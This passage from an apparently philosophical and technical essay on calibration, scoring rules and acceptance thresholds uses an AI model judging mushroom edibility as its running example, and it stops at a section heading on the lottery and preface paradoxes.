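Conditionalization does not correct the agent's confidence either. If its credence in A is 1, then for any evidence E that it considers possible, its credence in A and E together equals its credence in E. Dividing the first by the second gives its new credence in A, which is still 1. An assistant that is certain a mushroom is edible can therefore remain certain after hearing that the flesh has turned blue, without breaking any rule of the theory. Only evidence to which it gave a credence of 0 could lower its credence, and the formula is undefined for such evidence because it would require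 dividing by zero.

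## What does calibration require beyond coherence?

The agent that is certain ticket 417 will win is coherent, but if it is just as certain of some ticket in every such lottery, only about one in 1,000 of its certainties will be true. Calibration rules this out because it compares credences with a record of what happened. The record has to be fairly long, since one outcome proves little about a credence between 0 and 1. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1983) remarks in *Calibration* that a meteorologist who announces a 0.8 chance of rain need not be ashamed if the day stays dry. But if it rains on only half of the days with that forecast over several years, the forecasts were too high.

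### Measuring calibration

Let a(p) be the share of true claims among those to which an agent gives a credence of p. The agent is perfectly calibrated if

a(p) = p

for every credence p that it uses. Often only a few claims have exactly the same credence, so researchers sort nearby credences into bins. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes how psychologists do this for a bridge player who forecasts whether she will win each hand. They sort her forecasts into ten bins, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1, and plot the share of hands she won in each bin against the bin's midpoint. The closer the points lie to the diagonal, the better calibrated she is.

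Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces such a plot to a single number. If bin b contains n_b of the N claims, with an average credence of c_b and a share a_b of true claims, then

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |a_b − c_b|

where the sum runs over all the bins. *StartLux-Decision* (2026), for example, used 15 bins to evaluate models that choose between options, taking the probability of the likeliest option as the model's confidence.

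The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. Suppose an agent gives 0.72 to 50 claims, of which 40 are true, and 0.78 to another 50, of which 35 are true. With ten equal-width bins, all 100 claims fall in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8. Their average credence is 0.75 and 75 of them are true, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the two groups are separated at 0.75. In each group, the credence differs from the fraction of true claims by 0.08, so the ECE is 0.08.

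Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem. If each bin contains one claim, a credence of 0.7 misses by 0.3 when the claim is true and by 0.7 when it is false. A perfectly calibrated agent with credences close to 0.7 would have an expected ECE of about 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins and claims, and it helps to know what a perfectly calibrated agent would score by chance on the same data.

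### Calibration and informativeness

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. Suppose 30 of 100 claims are true. One forecaster gives every claim a credence of 0.3. A second gives 0.6 to 40 claims, of which 24 are true, and 0.1 to the other 60, of which 6 are true. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second forecaster's credences help distinguish true claims from false ones.

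Van Fraassen proves a lemma that explains why calibration can't distinguish forecasters who sort days coarsely from those who sort them finely. If a forecaster sorts days into classes and announces, for each day, the true frequency of rain in its class, the forecasts will be perfectly calibrated however coarse the classes are, even if a single class contains every day.

The Brier score does separate them. Among claims with credence p, of which a share a are true, the average score is

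a(1 − p)² + (1 − a)p² = (p − a)² + a(1 − a)

The term (p − a)² is the penalty for miscalibration. The term a(1 − a) remains even if the agent is calibrated, and it is small only when nearly all of these claims are true or nearly all are false. Now average over all the claims, and let m be the share of all claims that are true, known as the base rate. The average of a(1 − a) is m(1 − m) minus the average of (a − m)², so

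Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average of (p − a)², and a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average of (a − m)², which is high when the credences separate true claims from false ones. Uncertainty is m(1 − m), which is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in the example. It depends only on the base rate, so no forecaster can change it. The forecaster who uses 0.6 and 0.1 has a resolution of 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06. The table adds a forecaster who sorts the claims in the same way but is overconfident about the 40 claims that are more likely to be true.

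| Credences | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for all | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.166 |

The overconfident forecaster is more accurate than the calibrated one who always says 0.3. Its fault is also easier to fix, because anyone with a record of its forecasts can treat its 0.8 as 0.6, which lowers its score to 0.15. This kind of correction can't improve a constant 0.3, because a constant forecast contains no information about which claims are true.

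### Calibrated but incoherent credences

Calibration doesn't guarantee coherence either. Suppose an agent considers 100 claims of one kind, X, and 100 of another, Y, together with the negation of each:

| Claims | Credence | Number of claims | Number true |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 100 | 25 |
| not-X | 0.75 | 100 | 75 |
| Y | 0.5 | 100 | 75 |
| not-Y | 0.25 | 100 | 25 |

Half of the 200 claims with a credence of 0.5 are true, and the other two credences also match their frequencies. Yet the credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1.25 for every X and 0.75 for every Y. A bookmaker could sell the agent tickets on each X and its negation, and buy tickets on each Y and its negation from the agent. The perfectly calibrated agent would lose $0.25 on every pair, or $50 in all.

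Following the accuracy argument makes this agent's calibration worse. The nearest coherent credences are 0.375 in X and 0.625 in not-X, and the reverse for Y and not-Y. They improve the Brier score for every pair, whichever claim in the pair is true, and lower the average score per claim from about 0.219 to 0.203. But 25% of the claims at 0.375 are true, and 75% of those at 0.625, so the ECE rises from 0 to 0.125. The agent was calibrated at 0.5 only because its overconfidence about X canceled its underconfidence about Y. It would be both coherent and calibrated with credences of 0.25 in X and not-Y, and 0.75 in Y and not-X.

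Van Fraassen gives an example of a different kind of incoherence. On each of 100 days, a forecaster gives a probability of 0.3 to rain, 0.5 to rain or snow, and 0.3 to rain, snow or hail. It never rains, but it snows on 50 days and hails without snow on 10 others. Half of the 100 claims at 0.5 are true, and so are 60 of the 200 claims at 0.3, so the forecaster is calibrated. But the forecaster gives a lower probability to rain, snow or hail than to rain or snow, which breaks the laws of probability.

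Credences like these can come from good statistics. An almanac might report that one day in five in Toronto brings rain or snow, and someone looking at a cold, overcast December sky might put the chance of snow at a third. Van Fraassen points out that each number can be a sensible estimate for its own class of days, the first for all days and the second for days like this one. They conflict if both are used for the same day, because snow cannot be more likely than rain or snow.

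### Is calibration a requirement of rationality?

To avoid these cases, van Fraassen requires calibration for each question separately, so that errors about hail can't make up for errors about rain. He uses this stricter version in an alternative to the Dutch book argument for the probability axioms. An opinion is unreasonable from the start if nothing that could happen later would vindicate it. Defenders of the Dutch book argument take vindication to mean not losing money on bets, while van Fraassen takes it to mean calibration.

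A single mushroom is either edible or not, so a credence of 0.8 can't match the frequency in a group of one. Van Fraassen therefore asks whether the credence could match the frequency in a larger, imagined group that the agent treats in the same way. Suppose an assistant gives 0.8 to "edible" and 0.35 to "not edible" for every mushroom in such a group. The two frequencies sum to 1 but the credences sum to 1.15, so at least one credence must differ from its frequency by 0.075 or more, however many mushrooms there are. Van Fraassen proves that credences can come as close as we like to calibration in some imagined group if and only if they obey the probability axioms. Abner Shimony (1988), in *An Adamite Derivation of the Principles of the Calculus of Probability*, also tried to derive the axioms from the link between credences and frequencies, and Joyce (2009) treats the two attempts as a single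 approach.

The argument supports coherence but gives much less support to calibration. An agent that is certain ticket 417 will win would be perfectly calibrated in an imagined series of lotteries that ticket 417 always won, so possible calibration permits the same baseless certainty that coherence does. Actual calibration excludes that certainty but depends partly on luck, since a forecaster who knows all the right frequencies can still be miscalibrated over an unusual run of days. Dawid proves in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent agent expects to be calibrated, so such an agent cannot find out by reflection that it is miscalibrated.

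In his 1998 paper on accuracy, Joyce rejected calibration as a goal, drawing on earlier work by Teddy Seidenfeld. An agent that gives 0.5 to both A and not-A is always perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of them is true. If A is true, an agent that gives 0.6 to A and 0.4 to not-A is closer to the truth about both, but it isn't calibrated. If calibration were the goal, the first agent would be doing better, even though its credences are less accurate.

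Seidenfeld also objected that a calibration score encourages forecasters to hedge. In the same example, an agent whose credences are 0.6 and 0.4 would have an ECE of 0.4 or 0.6 if it announced them and they fell into separate bins. Announcing 0.5 for both claims would guarantee an ECE of 0. Calibration error is therefore not a proper score, and training a model on it alone could reward the model for hiding its actual credences.

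Williams and Pettigrew (2023), in *Consequences of Calibration*, defend a more modest role for calibration. They start from Ramsey's remark about yellow toadstools, which compares only assignments that give every claim the same credence. It ranks 0.5 for both A and not-A above 0.6 for both, but does not rank 0.5 and 0.5 against 0.6 and 0.4, so Joyce's example is no objection to it. Any continuous, additive score that agrees with Ramsey's ranking also improves when a credence moves closer to the truth.

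Pettigrew earlier gave calibration a larger role. He assumed that inaccuracy is the distance from an agent's credences to their calibrated versions plus the inaccuracy of those versions. Levinstein objected that this makes the assessment of one credence depend on the agent's credences in other claims. Ramsey's principle avoids the problem because the proportion of unwholesome toadstools doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Williams and Pettigrew show that, for continuous and additive scores, the principle is enough to derive the assumption Levinstein objected to. It therefore seems better to give calibration the more modest role of helping to identify good measures of accuracy than to treat it as a goal that competes with accuracy.

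### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can build a long record of good calibration without knowing anything about the weather, as Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998). They treat forecasting as a game against Nature, an opponent who picks the weather to make the forecasts miscalibrated. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule can't guarantee calibration, because Nature can send rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and a dry day otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 0.5. But a forecaster who randomizes can bring the forecasts as close as desired to the observed frequencies in the long run, whatever Nature does. This holds even if Nature sees everything except the result of the randomization, as Gupta and Ramdas explain in *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022).

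A small example shows why randomizing helps. Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 0.1. So far, the days with a forecast of 0.5 have had 10 more rainy days than that forecast implies, and those with a forecast of 0.6 have had 10 fewer. The forecaster now tosses a coin to choose between 0.5 and 0.6.

- If it rains, a forecast of 0.5 increases the surplus by 0.5, while a forecast of 0.6 reduces the shortfall by 0.4. The total error rises by 0.05 on average.
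- If it stays dry, a forecast of 0.5 reduces the surplus by 0.5, while a forecast of 0.6 increases the shortfall by 0.6. The total error again rises by 0.05 on average.

Nature gains nothing by choosing one kind of weather over the other, because its choice can't depend on how the coin landed. With a finer scale of forecasts, the average rise would be even smaller. Unless the record for some forecast is exactly balanced, the forecaster can always find two neighboring forecasts like these. It can't rain too rarely on days with a forecast of 0 or too often on days with a forecast of 1, so somewhere on the scale a forecast with too much rain must sit next to one with too little.

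Hart (2015) outlines a more general proof. If the forecasts come from a finite scale and the number of days is fixed, the game is finite. A forecaster who knew Nature's strategy could work out the chance of rain each day and announce the nearest forecast on the scale, which would give good calibration over enough days. The minimax theorem then implies that a forecaster who randomizes can guarantee equally good calibration without knowing Nature's strategy.

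A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing any meteorology, using only a record of past forecasts and outcomes. Foster and Hart (2023) take this as a reason to doubt that calibration is a good test of expertise. In their example, it rains every other day. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry day. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.25 and 0 respectively.

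The method has limited practical use for an AI assistant because it requires learning the outcome of each forecast, and assistants seldom find out whether their answers were right. It can also be slow. Gupta and Ramdas prove that, in general, the best guaranteed error after T forecasts shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many forecasts. Still, the theorem shows that good calibration over a long period does not prove that a forecaster has knowledge.

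### When average calibration is not enough

Suppose an assistant gives a credence of 0.9 to 1,000 claims about history and 1,000 about medicine. It is right about 990 of the historical claims and 810 of the medical ones. Since 1,800 of the 2,000 claims are true, the assistant is perfectly calibrated on average. But a user who asks only about medicine gets 190 false claims, when a credence of 0.9 suggests 100. With an acceptance threshold of 0.85, the assistant accepts all the medical claims, although only 81% of them are true.

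*Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports a similar problem with Jev, a decision model tested as a detector of alignment failures in AI systems. Its ECE was only 0.047 when all 31 benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) were pooled, but the median for individual benchmarks was 0.168. Small samples explain only some of the difference, because a perfectly calibrated model would have had a median of 0.074. Jev ranked cases well within each benchmark. Its main error was in judging how common positive cases were, and its average probability differed from their true share by a median of 0.125.

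*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposes a stronger requirement called multicalibration. The credences must be approximately calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap, as medical questions and questions in Spanish do. One way to achieve this is to find a group where a credence doesn't match the frequency, correct it, and repeat. Each correction improves the Brier score. For example, changing 0.9 to 0.81 for the medical claims lowers their average score by 0.09², or 0.0081. The score can't fall below 0, so the process must end if every correction is above some minimum size.

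The paper proves that, for any collection of large groups, some multicalibrated predictor is only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. The groups have to be large because frequencies in small groups are unreliable, and in a group of one claim only a credence of 0 or 1 could be calibrated. Multicalibration does not guarantee calibration on groups outside the collection. Suppose the collection includes medical claims but not the subgroup about rare illnesses. If 80% of the medical claims concern common illnesses and are true 90% of the time, while the rest concern rare illnesses and are true only 45% of the time, a credence of 0.81 in every medical claim is calibrated for medicine as a whole but far too high for rare illnesses.

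People often want calibrated credences for making decisions. A hospital deciding whether to order a test can use a calibrated credence as the probability of disease when it calculates the expected cost of each option. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) points out that the hospital can therefore account for costs after a model has been trained rather than during training.

Some decisions need less than full calibration. Suppose an assistant with an acceptance threshold of 0.85 has equal numbers of claims at 0.92 and 0.98, of which 96% and 94% respectively are true. Neither credence is calibrated, but the assistant accepts all the claims and correctly expects 5% of them to be false. In 2021, Roshni Sahoo and co-authors proposed threshold calibration for forecasts of numerical quantities, which requires a forecast to correctly predict the average loss from decisions that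 depend on whether the quantity is above or below a cutoff. For an assistant that accepts claims, the analogous requirement is that the average credence on each side of the threshold matches the share of true claims there.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) connects this idea to the losses that miscalibration causes. It examines how much a decision-maker could gain by adjusting a predictor's credences before using them. If the adjustments must preserve the order of the credences, the possible gain is small exactly when the calibration error above and below every threshold is small.

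A low ECE does not guarantee good decisions at a particular threshold. An ECE of 0.02 could mean that every credence is wrong by 0.02, or that a tenth of them are wrong by 0.2 and the rest are perfect. If that tenth are the claims held at 0.9, only 70% of them might be true. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) studies decision-makers who know only a limit on a predictor's miscalibration and want to guard against the worst case. It finds that even slight miscalibration may be a reason to change the threshold.

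Calibration becomes much harder when a question has many possible answers. An image classifier that distinguishes ten skin conditions gives a probability to each. Even if it rounded every probability to the nearest tenth, there would be 92,378 combinations summing to 1, and checking full calibration would require enough images for each combination it used. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, note that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of classes. They propose decision calibration, which requires only that a chosen set of decision-makers be unable to distinguish the predicted probabilities from the true ones by the losses from their decisions. If the set includes every possible decision-maker, this is the same as full calibration. Decision calibration becomes more practical if each decision-maker has only a limited number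 of actions, such as treating a skin lesion, taking a biopsy or doing nothing. In tests on images of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, their method led to better decisions than existing ways of recalibrating a classifier.

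## How confident is confident enough to accept a claim?

An assistant with a credence of 0.8 that a mushroom is edible still has to decide what to tell the user, and good calibration doesn't settle whether 0.8 is high enough to accept the claim. The philosopher Richard Foley thought it is rational to believe a claim exactly when it is rational to have a sufficiently high credence in it. He called this the Lockean thesis, after some remarks by John Locke. Applied to acceptance, the thesis requires a credence above the acceptance threshold, t.

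The thesis does not specify the threshold. As the philosopher Rosanna Keefe notes, any choice below 1 looks arbitrary, because it is hard to explain why it should be 0.75 and not 0.749. A threshold of 1 would avoid the problem, but an assistant that used it could accept almost nothing. A better solution is to set the threshold according to what the agent stands to gain by being right and lose by being wrong.

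### Deriving the threshold

Let r be the payoff for accepting a true claim, −w the payoff for accepting a false one and a the payoff for abstaining. An agent with credence c in a claim expects cr − (1 − c)w from accepting it, so accepting is better than abstaining when

cr − (1 − c)w > a

Adding w to both sides gives c(r + w) > a + w, so the threshold is

t = (a + w) / (r + w)

Researchers can state payoffs like these in the instructions they give a model. Here are three examples:

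| True claim accepted | False claim accepted | Abstention | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −3 | 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| +1 | −9 | 0 | 9/10 = 0.9 |
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4/2 = 0.7 |

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.8 in a claim, and accepting the claim earns 1 point if it is true and incurs a penalty if it is false. If abstaining earns 0, the agent should accept when the penalty is 3, because accepting has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. It should abstain when the penalty is 9, because the expected score falls to 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. If abstaining earns 0.4 and the penalty is 1, the agent should accept, because the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

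The threshold t depends only on how much better accepting a true claim is than abstaining, r − a, and how much worse accepting a false one is, w + a. It equals the second difference divided by the sum of the two. Multiplying every payoff by 1,000, or adding 5 to each, therefore leaves it unchanged. If mistakes and abstentions both have a payoff of 0, t is 0 and it is always worth guessing.

A higher threshold prevents errors but reduces coverage, the share of questions the agent answers. Suppose a calibrated assistant faces 100 questions. Its credence in its best answer is 0.95 for 40 of them, 0.8 for 30, 0.6 for 20 and 0.4 for 10. The table shows the expected results at four thresholds, with 1 point for each correct answer, 0 for each abstention and a penalty of 1, 3 or 9 points for each error.

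| Threshold | Coverage | Errors | Answers that are correct | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 22 | 78% | 56 | 12 | −120 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 16 | 82% | 58 | 26 | −70 |
| 0.75 | 70% | 8 | 89% | 54 | 38 | −10 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 2 | 95% | 36 | 32 | 20 |

The best thresholds for the three penalties are the ones the formula gives, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The expected accuracy differs from the threshold. With t at 0.75, 89% of the accepted answers are correct, because many of them have credences well above 0.75.

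### The same rule for classifiers and for beliefs

Engineers who build classifiers know this as Chow's rule. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) studied pattern recognition systems that can reject a case, leaving it undecided. If the loss is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct classification and k for a rejection, then r = 0, w = 1 and a = −k, so t = 1 − k. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and k = 0.2. The classifier should answer "positive" if the probability of that class is above 0.8, answer "negative" if it is below 0.2, and otherwise reject the case. With more than two classes, it should choose the most probable class if its probability exceeds 1 − k. The loss from rejection can vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). A clinic with a specialist next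 door loses little by referring doubtful scans, so it should use a higher threshold than a clinic whose nearest specialist is hours away.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates. In the example with 100 questions, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.9 makes the assistant abstain on 30 questions where its credence is 0.8. If the assistant is calibrated, about 20% of those answers would have been wrong, so we can estimate without checking any answers that abstaining prevents about 6 errors.

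The rule requires the agent to know only which side of the threshold its credence is on. If t is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the credence is 0.88 or 0.96. Wheeler (2014), in *Character Matching and the Locke Pocket of Belief*, describes a patient who has drunk from one of two bottles in the dark. Rest is worth 1 if he drank from bottle A and 0.1 if he drank from B, while pumping his stomach is worth 0 if he drank from A and 0.9 if he drank from B. Rest is the better treatment if the probability of A is above 0.444. The patient can say only that A is more likely than B, but this puts the probability of A above 0.5, so the doctor can choose rest.

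Philosophers have reached the same formula by asking what an agent should believe if it values true beliefs and dislikes false ones. The title character of Easwaran's *Dr. Truthlove* (2016) has those values. Kevin Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, gives a true belief the value T, a false belief the negative value F and the absence of a belief the value 0. An agent then maximizes its expected accuracy by believing only the claims with a credence above −F / (T − F), and all of them. If T = 1 and F = −2, the threshold is 2/3. Easwaran proved the result first, though he aimed to reduce credences to beliefs and Dorst aims to do the reverse. *Dutch Strategies Accuracy Dominance Lockean Beliefs and their Plannings* (2025) calls it the Easwaran-Dorst theorem.

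Dorst also argues that the penalty for a false belief must be larger than the reward for a true one. Otherwise, an agent could improve its score by believing both that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails, since one of the two is sure to be true. If the reward and penalty don't vary from claim to claim, this condition puts the threshold above 0.5.

In the 1960s, Carl Hempel and Isaac Levi had already weighed the value of true beliefs against the badness of false ones, but they did not arrive at this rule. Dorst attributes this to their further requirement that agents accept everything that follows from what they accept. An agent that accepts two claims must then also accept their conjunction, which may be less probable than either, so it cannot assess each claim separately. For a single claim considered alone, their approach leads to the same kind of calculation.

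Scoring beliefs and credences together causes a problem for the accuracy argument for coherence. *How inaccurate is your total doxastic state?* (2014) describes an agent with credences of 0.6 in X and 0.5 in not-X. A true belief scores 0.4 and a false one scores −0.6, so the threshold for belief is 0.6 and the agent just counts as believing X. The nearest coherent credences, 0.55 and 0.45, would improve its total Brier score by 0.005 whether or not X is true. But an agent that adopted them would have to give up its belief in X, and would lose 0.4 if X were true. No alternative that respects the threshold does better in every case. Dorst's solution is for the agent to correct its credences first and leave its beliefs alone, which improves its accuracy whether or not X is true. The agent then drops its belief in X, because at a credence of 0.55 the belief has an expected value of 0.55 × 0.4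 − 0.45 × 0.6 = −0.05.

### Who sets the payoffs?

The formula replaces one arbitrary number with three that need justifying. Dorst's payoffs measure how much an agent cares about truth and error, but the payoffs for a claim about a poisonous mushroom seem to depend instead on how bad it would be for someone to eat the mushroom.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid moral judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so they have to decide how much evidence is enough, and Rudner thought this depends on how serious a mistake would be, morally. In his example, accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient takes much more confidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is not defective, because a mistake about the drug could kill people.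 Rudner also wondered how improbable a runaway chain reaction had to be before the Manhattan Project scientists were willing to test the first atomic bomb. Philosophers now call his reasoning the argument from inductive risk, using Hempel's term for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

In this argument, values affect the threshold for accepting a claim but not the credence in it. A user's hope that a mushroom is edible isn't evidence that it is, so that hope should not affect the assistant's credence.

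One reply is that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to accept. Jeffrey (1956) defends a version of this view in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. Someone who tests a batch of polio vaccine may not know whether it is for children or for pet monkeys. Suppose the evidence gives a probability of 0.99 that the batch contains no active virus, and that the right threshold is 0.95 for a vet and 0.9999 for a children's doctor. If the scientist accepts that the batch is safe, the doctor may inject children with it too readily, but if the scientist doesn't, the vet may throw away a useful vaccine. Using the strictest threshold for every decision would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. The problem is worse for scientific laws, which people apply to countless decisions. If the scientist instead reports 0.99, both the vet and the doctor can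 make the right decision.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.99 thereby accepts another hypothesis, that the probability is 0.99. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. This is convincing for credences, since an agent can have a credence of 0.99 without first accepting a claim about its own credence. It is less convincing for reports, because a scientist who publishes a probability asserts something that could be wrong and must decide when the analysis is good enough to publish. The same applies to reporting a probability elicited from a language model, since that figure can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

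Jeffrey also admitted that his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports hypotheses, would be hard to put into practice and doesn't resemble science as we know it. Textbooks on electrodynamics, for example, state Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them.

Levi raised a different objection to Rudner's argument, that accepting a hypothesis is not the same as acting on it. A historian can accept a claim about the Roman grain supply because it is well supported, without having any practical decision to make. The payoffs might then reflect only the value of truth and information, as they do for Dorst. But acceptance is harder to separate from action when an assistant tells someone that a mushroom is edible.

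Jeffrey allowed that a scientist could also resolve the conflict by making a separate decision for each use. An assistant can do this more easily than the author of a textbook because it usually answers one person at a time. It can ask whether the user wants to eat the mushroom or only photograph it. If it cannot find out, reporting a credence of 0.8 is more useful than a plain yes or no. But an assistant that buys or cooks things on a user's behalf has to act, so somebody must still choose the payoffs.

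### Fixed and moving thresholds

An agent with a fixed threshold accepts the same claims whenever it has the same credences. If the threshold rises with the stakes, an agent may stop accepting a claim without learning anything new. Jason Stanley summed up the second view as "The more you care, the less you know". Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath similarly connect justified belief with whether it is rational to act as if the claim were true. Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder hold that to believe something is to rely on it as a premise in reasoning, which can be reasonable for a trivial decision but not for a dangerous one.

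On a test Brian Weatherson proposed in 2005, an agent believes a claim, roughly, if becoming certain of it would not change what the agent does. Suppose an assistant has a credence of 0.98 that a mushroom is edible. If a good meal is worth 1, poisoning is worth −200 and skipping the meal is worth 0, the expected value of eating the mushroom is 0.98 − 4 = −3.02. The assistant should advise against eating it but would change that advice if it became certain, so it doesn't believe that the mushroom is edible. If the only choice is between two captions for a photograph, certainty would probably change nothing, so the assistant does believe that the mushroom is edible. For a simple choice between accepting and abstaining, the test gives the same answer as a threshold that moves with the stakes, which is 200/201, or about 0.995, for the meal. But Weatherson (2024) argues in *Rationality* that someone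 can rationally have a credence of 1 in a claim without believing it. If so, no threshold, fixed or moving, is enough to define belief.

Wheeler accepts that belief depends on practical interests but denies that it depends on the size of the stake alone. In his first example, a farmer treats a flu vaccine as safe for his pigs but not for his children. Wheeler uses a second example to argue that caring more about the children does not always call for more confidence. A strain of *E. coli* infects a third of both pigs and children. Without treatment, pigs nearly always recover and children rarely survive. An antibiotic kills 1 in 15 of those treated, whether pigs or children. The farmer should give it to the children and not to the pigs.

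The threshold formula explains why. The claim in question is that the antibiotic will not kill the individual who takes it, which has a probability of 14/15, or about 0.93. Let a death cost 1 and survival cost nothing, and suppose for simplicity that every untreated, infected child dies and that the antibiotic always prevents the disease. For a child, r = 0, w = 1 and a = −1/3, so

t = (−1/3 + 1) / (0 + 1) = 2/3

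The probability is well above this threshold. Untreated pigs recover, so for them a is about 0 and the threshold is about 1, which means the farmer should not treat them. Counting a child's death as a million times worse than a pig's would not change the child's threshold, because it would multiply all the payoffs for the child by the same amount.

Wheeler is right that the ratio of risk to reward sets the threshold, which follows from the formula. But he also concludes that the farmer fully believes the antibiotic is non-toxic to his children. That seems wrong, because a farmer who gives his children a drug that kills 1 in 15 presumably knows it is dangerous and gives it anyway. Levi's distinction between accepting a claim and acting on it is useful in cases like this. An assistant could recommend the antibiotic to the farmer, but it should not tell him it is safe.

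Dorst thinks the threshold can also depend on the question someone asks. Suppose Steve has 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery and 520 other people have one each. If asked who will win, most people would say they think Steve will, even though he will probably lose. Dorst thinks this is because the question requires a name, which reduces the penalty for naming the wrong person. If T = 1 and F changes from −2 to −0.923, the threshold falls from 0.667 to just under 0.48. If the question is whether Steve will win or lose, the two answers have the same payoffs, and people say they think he will lose.

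These beliefs are weaker than acceptance. By Dorst's own account, someone who thinks that Steve will win should not assert it or use it as a premise, because both require being sure. An assistant should make this distinction in its replies. At 0.48 confidence, it can reasonably say "I think Steve will win" but not "Steve will win."

### Why accept anything at all?

If reporting credences is useful, an agent could perhaps keep its credences and never accept any claim. According to Wheeler, Jeffrey and other defenders of probability complain that a threshold throws away good information. An agent with a threshold of 0.75 treats a claim with a credence of 0.76 the same as one with a credence of 0.99.

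The usual defense of acceptance is that it simplifies reasoning. Julia Staffel says that outright beliefs let people ignore small chances of error. Ten claims, each of which could be true or false, have 1,024 possible combinations. An agent that accepts eight of the claims has only four combinations left to consider. But the small chances of error that it ignores can add up when it combines many accepted claims.

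Dorst doubts that this requires a separate state of belief. People with limited abilities may have rough or conflicting credences, and he thinks those credences explain their behavior without beliefs. When people need a premise, he thinks they can use what they are certain of, where what counts as certain varies with the context. But raising a credence to 1 for convenience would be risky, since conditionalization could never lower it again. It is safer to treat the claim as true for one task and keep the credence at 0.98, so that the agent can reconsider when the stakes or the evidence change.

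The need to act shows only that an agent must choose, not that it must accept a claim. Jeffrey observed that someone who skates on a frozen lake cannot arrange to fall only part of the way in if the ice breaks, but he did not think the skater therefore has to accept that the ice is thick enough. If the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and skating is as good as getting wet is bad, the skater can compare expected values and decide to skate. The better argument for acceptance is that it makes reasoning manageable.

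Wheeler adds that credences cannot replace every all-or-nothing judgment. Before assigning probabilities, an agent has to decide which possibilities to include. An assistant that has never considered whether a mushroom is a poisonous lookalike cannot give that possibility a sensible credence.

### When the credence is too high

Chow's rule is optimal only if the classifier uses the true probabilities. In practice, people can put estimated probabilities into the formula instead, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains. If the estimates are too high, the classifier accepts cases that it should reject.

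Suppose an assistant has a credence of 0.9 in each of 100 claims about rare mushrooms, but only 70 of them are true. It gains 1 point for each true claim it accepts, loses 3 for each false one and gets 0 for abstaining, so its threshold for accepting a claim is 0.75. It accepts all 100 and expects to score 90 − 30 = 60, but it scores 70 − 90 = −20. With a credence of 0.7 in each claim, it would have abstained and scored 0.

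Not every inflated credence does this kind of damage. If the assistant had a credence of 0.7 in claims that are true only half the time, it would still abstain. A credence of 0.99 in claims that are true 90% of the time would not change its decision at this threshold either. But if the penalty rose from 3 to 20, the threshold would rise to about 0.95, and the assistant would accept these claims when it should abstain.

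Raising the threshold for every claim can prevent losses on some topics but sacrifice gains on others. Suppose the assistant also gives 0.9 to each of 100 claims about common mushrooms, of which 90 are true. With the original payoffs, these earn it 90 − 30 = 60 points, so its total is 40 after the 20-point loss on rare mushrooms. With a threshold of 0.95 for all claims, it would abstain on both groups and score 0. It would score 60 if it kept the threshold of 0.75 for common mushrooms and used 0.95 for rare ones.

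*Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a similar remedy for classifiers. It shows that Chow's rule does not give the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and recommends using different thresholds for different classes. In tests on remote-sensing images, this worked better than a single threshold. Lowering the assistant's credence in the claims about rare mushrooms to 0.7 would have the same effect as setting a separate threshold for them.

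## What happens when accepted claims are combined?

The threshold formula applies to one claim at a time, but an assistant that remembers its earlier answers will use several of them together. It may accept that a mushroom is a chanterelle, that chanterelles are safe to eat and that the user has no allergies, and then conclude that the user can eat it. Each claim may have passed the threshold, but the argument relies on all three being true. Two paradoxes from the 1960s show how this can go wrong.

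### The lottery and the preface

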